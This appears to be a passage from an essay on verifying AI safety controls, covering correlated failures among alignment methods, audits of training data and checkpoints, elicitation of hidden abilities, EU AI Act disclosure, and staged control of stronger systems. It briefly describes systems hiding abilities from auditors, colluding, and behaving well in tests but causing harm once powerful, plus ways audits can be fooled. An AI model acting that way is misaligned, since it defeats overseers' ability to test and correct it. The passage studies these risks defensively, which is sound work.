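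Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for shared weaknesses in seven methods for making AI systems safe by considering seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in capability or collusion between systems. Training on people's ratings, training on an AI system's ratings, and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one are three of the cheaper methods, and they share almost all their weaknesses. Developers apply all three after the usual pre-training, so a problem in pre-training can affect them all. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable method to a more reliable one if it fails in different circumstances from other methods.

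They call their analysis exploratory, and it is inconsistent in places. For example, their table shows no problems with deception or collusion for iterated amplification, but they write in the text that both are possible. The methods they analyze also differ from Drexler's controls. But one of their seven conditions, an unwillingness to pay for safety, could undermine every control in the heat exchanger plan.

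A developer can measure some of the dependence between controls by planting harmless test items. Suppose the team inserts 1,000 marked documents and two filters each miss 100 of them. If the filters were independent, about 10 documents would get past both. If 60 do, the second filter adds much less protection than its own error rate suggests. This test covers only the kinds of items the team thinks to plant, so it helps to have people who did not build the system choose them.

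### Records of the training process

Records can show whether the developer followed the plan. The simplest is a data manifest, a list of every training file with its source and hash. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and it changes completely if even one character of the file changes. The developer can also publish hashes of its checkpoints without releasing the checkpoints. An auditor who later receives the files can confirm that nobody has altered them since. But matching hashes do not prove that the developer trained on those files or that it used no others.

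Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a way to check this. The developer gives an auditor the data, the code, the settings and the checkpoints. The check then has four parts:

1. The developer must calculate a random seed from the hashes of all the training data. The seed fixes the network's starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character of one document would change the whole order, so a developer can't easily invent a cleaner dataset afterwards that fits the same checkpoints.
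2. The auditor tests each checkpoint on a sample of the data that the developer claims to have used just before it. Networks temporarily do better on text they have just seen.
3. The auditor looks for unusually large changes in the weights between checkpoints.
4. The auditor repeats the training for any suspicious segments, along with a few random ones, and checks that the results are close to the developer's.

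The second part uses a simple measure of memorisation,

M = average loss on unseen text − loss on the claimed text.

If the average loss on unseen text is 3.2 and the loss on a claimed document is 3.0, M is 0.2. Choi and colleagues found that M usually peaked at the checkpoint immediately after the network trained on the document, then faded. Testing 1% of the data this way takes about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, because the auditor needs four sets of measurements, each on 1% of the data, and measuring a loss takes about a third as much computation as a training step. Repeating segments takes additional computation.

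The researchers tried to defeat their own method, mainly using a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 trained on 8.8 billion tokens. In one attempt, they joined the beginning of one training run to the end of another, which caused a jump in the weights and a sudden drop in memorisation of earlier data. In another, they hid the jump by inventing intermediate checkpoints, but these showed no sign of having memorised the claimed data. The method also detected when a developer had left out small amounts of the data it claimed to have used.

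Secret additions are harder to detect, because the auditor cannot test whether the model has memorized a document without having that document. In the experiments, adding code equal to 5% of one segment, or about 0.3% of the whole run, still produced a visible change in the weights, and repeating the segment confirmed it. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition to a few segments could escape detection. This seriously limits how well knowledge controls can be verified, because hazardous text may be an even smaller share of the data.

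The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, in which the system's own behaviour produces much of the data during training, because nobody can calculate a seed from data that does not exist yet. Developers now use reinforcement learning heavily, so for many current models the method would cover pre-training but leave out a large part of what shapes behaviour. The auditor also needs access to confidential data and weights, and hardware similar to the developer's.

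Different chips can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different totals. These differences grow over a long training run, and an auditor who has to allow for them may also let through a small deliberate change. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method that calculates at higher precision than the result needs and rounds along the way. The trainer shares some of its rounding decisions so that the auditor can make the same ones. The method reproduced training exactly on three types of Nvidia chip, but only for networks of 23 million and 117 million parameters.

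*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) applied exact replay to larger models, for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model. The company records a hash for every training step and seals the records before the auditor chooses which steps to repeat. An auditor who checks ten of 200 steps at random has a 5% chance of selecting a single false step, or a 41% chance of selecting at least one of them if ten are false. To improve these odds, the auditor checks more of the steps with unusual losses or weight changes.

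The researchers tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model by planting three faults in 100 training steps. A random audit accepted its first seven targets and rejected the eighth, because the record showed no change in the weights but replay produced one. The audit stopped there, and separate targeted checks caught the other two faults. At this scale, the audit took about 145 seconds, or 40% of the 363 seconds needed for training.

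In tests on a smaller model, concentrating on unusual steps reduced the time for a full audit by 49% and 67% when the fault was an altered learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. It increased the time by 38% when the fault was a skipped update, because skipped updates did not look unusual. The auditor does not know in advance which fault to expect. Making the 7-billion-parameter model's training exactly repeatable slowed it by 13% to 50%, and the auditor needed matching chips and software.

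The heat exchanger designer would be much easier to verify. Training 20 million parameters on 2 billion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A chip that performs 10¹⁴ useful operations a second could repeat the entire run in 40 minutes, so the auditor would not need to choose samples. The same chip would take about 32 years to repeat just 1% of a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

Even a full replay confirms only that the developer followed the recorded procedure. If a company openly lists harmful data and trains on it exactly as agreed, it will pass Xia and colleagues' audit. Someone still has to judge whether the procedure was safe and test the resulting model.

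### Trying to bring out a hidden ability

Elicitation means trying to bring out an ability that a system may have, using better prompts, tools or further training. For the heat exchanger designer, the most useful method would be to fine-tune it on an excluded subject and compare it with an untrained network of the same size. If both learn at the same rate, the designer probably had no head start.

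A successful attempt proves that the system can reach at least that level of performance. A failed attempt proves much less. If evaluators try n methods and get scores of A₁ to Aₙ, the system's greatest possible score, A, satisfies

A ≥ max(A₁, …, Aₙ).

This is a lower bound, and further failures do not make it an upper bound, because the next method might do better. For example, an evaluator who retrained Shilov and colleagues' models for only 50 steps would have seen RMU fail but could not have known how much longer selective gradient masking would hold.

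Evaluators put very different amounts of effort into such tests in 2025 and 2026. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attempts to retrain their filtered models on the excluded papers used less than 0.06% as much text as the original training, and would cost about $100 each at $3 per chip-hour. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make them as capable as it could in biology and hacking, and let the biology version search the web. This is a more demanding test than fine-tuning on papers, but a government with a larger budget and secret data could still go further.

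Automated auditors make it easier to run many tests. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), the auditor can read samples of the model's earlier work on a published benchmark before looking for unwanted behaviour. The study found that results can depend on the background information the auditor receives. Evaluators should therefore record what information they gave the auditor and repeat important tests with different information.

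They can also test their own methods on models with known hidden abilities. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a system has a particular ability, and evaluators look for it without success. If their methods find 90% of abilities that other people have deliberately hidden, the chance falls to

(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%.

If the methods find only 30% of the planted abilities, a failed attempt lowers the probability of a hidden ability to about 15%. This calculation assumes that real hidden abilities are as easy to find as planted ones, which is uncertain. But it gives the developer some basis for deciding whether a failed attempt is reassuring, which the amount of effort alone does not.

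Records and elicitation make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Choi and colleagues point out that developers can hide abilities from auditors who can only query a finished model. An auditor who knows the training data can aim tests at the subjects that data covers. Elicitation can reveal an ability that nobody expected the recorded data to produce.

### What outsiders can see

Members of the public can rarely carry out either kind of check on a commercial model, but the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under a template the European Commission issued in July 2025, developers must name large public datasets and describe other sources in general terms, including licensed data, users' data and text from other AI models. For websites they collected themselves, most companies must list the top 10% of domains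 by the amount of content taken. Developers must also describe how they respected copyright holders' objections and removed illegal material.

The summary is meant to be broad, partly so that copyright holders can find out whether a developer may have used their work, while companies can still protect their trade secrets. It is much less useful for checking a knowledge control, because developers do not have to list individual documents, say exactly how much came from each source, or publish a filter's error rates. A small website with detailed instructions for something dangerous could fall outside the top 10%. The summary also contains no hashes or checkpoints that an outsider could use to confirm it.

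Officials can see more than the public. On request, developers must give the EU's AI Office technical documentation on a model's size, training methods, computation and data selection. The documentation is still the developer's own account, though officials can ask further questions.

Some research groups publish far more. EleutherAI released its Pythia models with the exact order of their training data, so Choi and colleagues could test their method on those models. A company could keep its data private and still offer similar evidence by letting an auditor work on a secure computer cluster. For the heat exchanger designer, the company could probably publish everything except the customers' designs.

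### Controlling more capable systems in stages

All these checks apply to one system at a time. Drexler hoped that people could use safely controlled systems to help develop and manage more capable ones. One objection is that such a sequence is unstable, because each generation has to control a more capable one, and an error in one may weaken the checks on all its successors. Even if each stage had only a 5% chance of an undetected serious failure, the chance of at least one such failure in eight stages would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. The chance per stage might also rise as the systems become harder to test. People who raise this objection think that controls can gain time, but that sufficiently capable systems must eventually have goals that are safe in themselves.

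Dependence makes the objection stronger. If one generation helps write the tests for the next, a flaw in its judgement becomes a common cause of failure in both. Dung and Mai describe a similar problem with using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. The supervisor may still be able to give useful feedback after a gradual improvement, but after a large jump it may no longer understand the work it has to judge.

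Drexler replies that developers do not have to choose all the controls in advance. They will build weaker systems before highly capable ones, so they will learn which designs are reliable, which fail and which behave in surprising ways, and can tighten the controls accordingly. Missing information also limits what a system can do, however intelligent it is.

This reply is convincing when failures are visible and small. If heat exchangers begin to leak, the developer can recall them, correct the simulator and return to an earlier checkpoint. The reply is much less convincing for a system that behaves well in every test and causes harm only when it has enough power, because developers may get no useful experience before the first serious failure. Developers could reduce this risk by increasing capability in small steps, keeping an independent team and older tools for each round of tests, and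 refusing to continue when they cannot explain a result. These rules would slow development, and a company would have to follow them even while competitors took larger steps.
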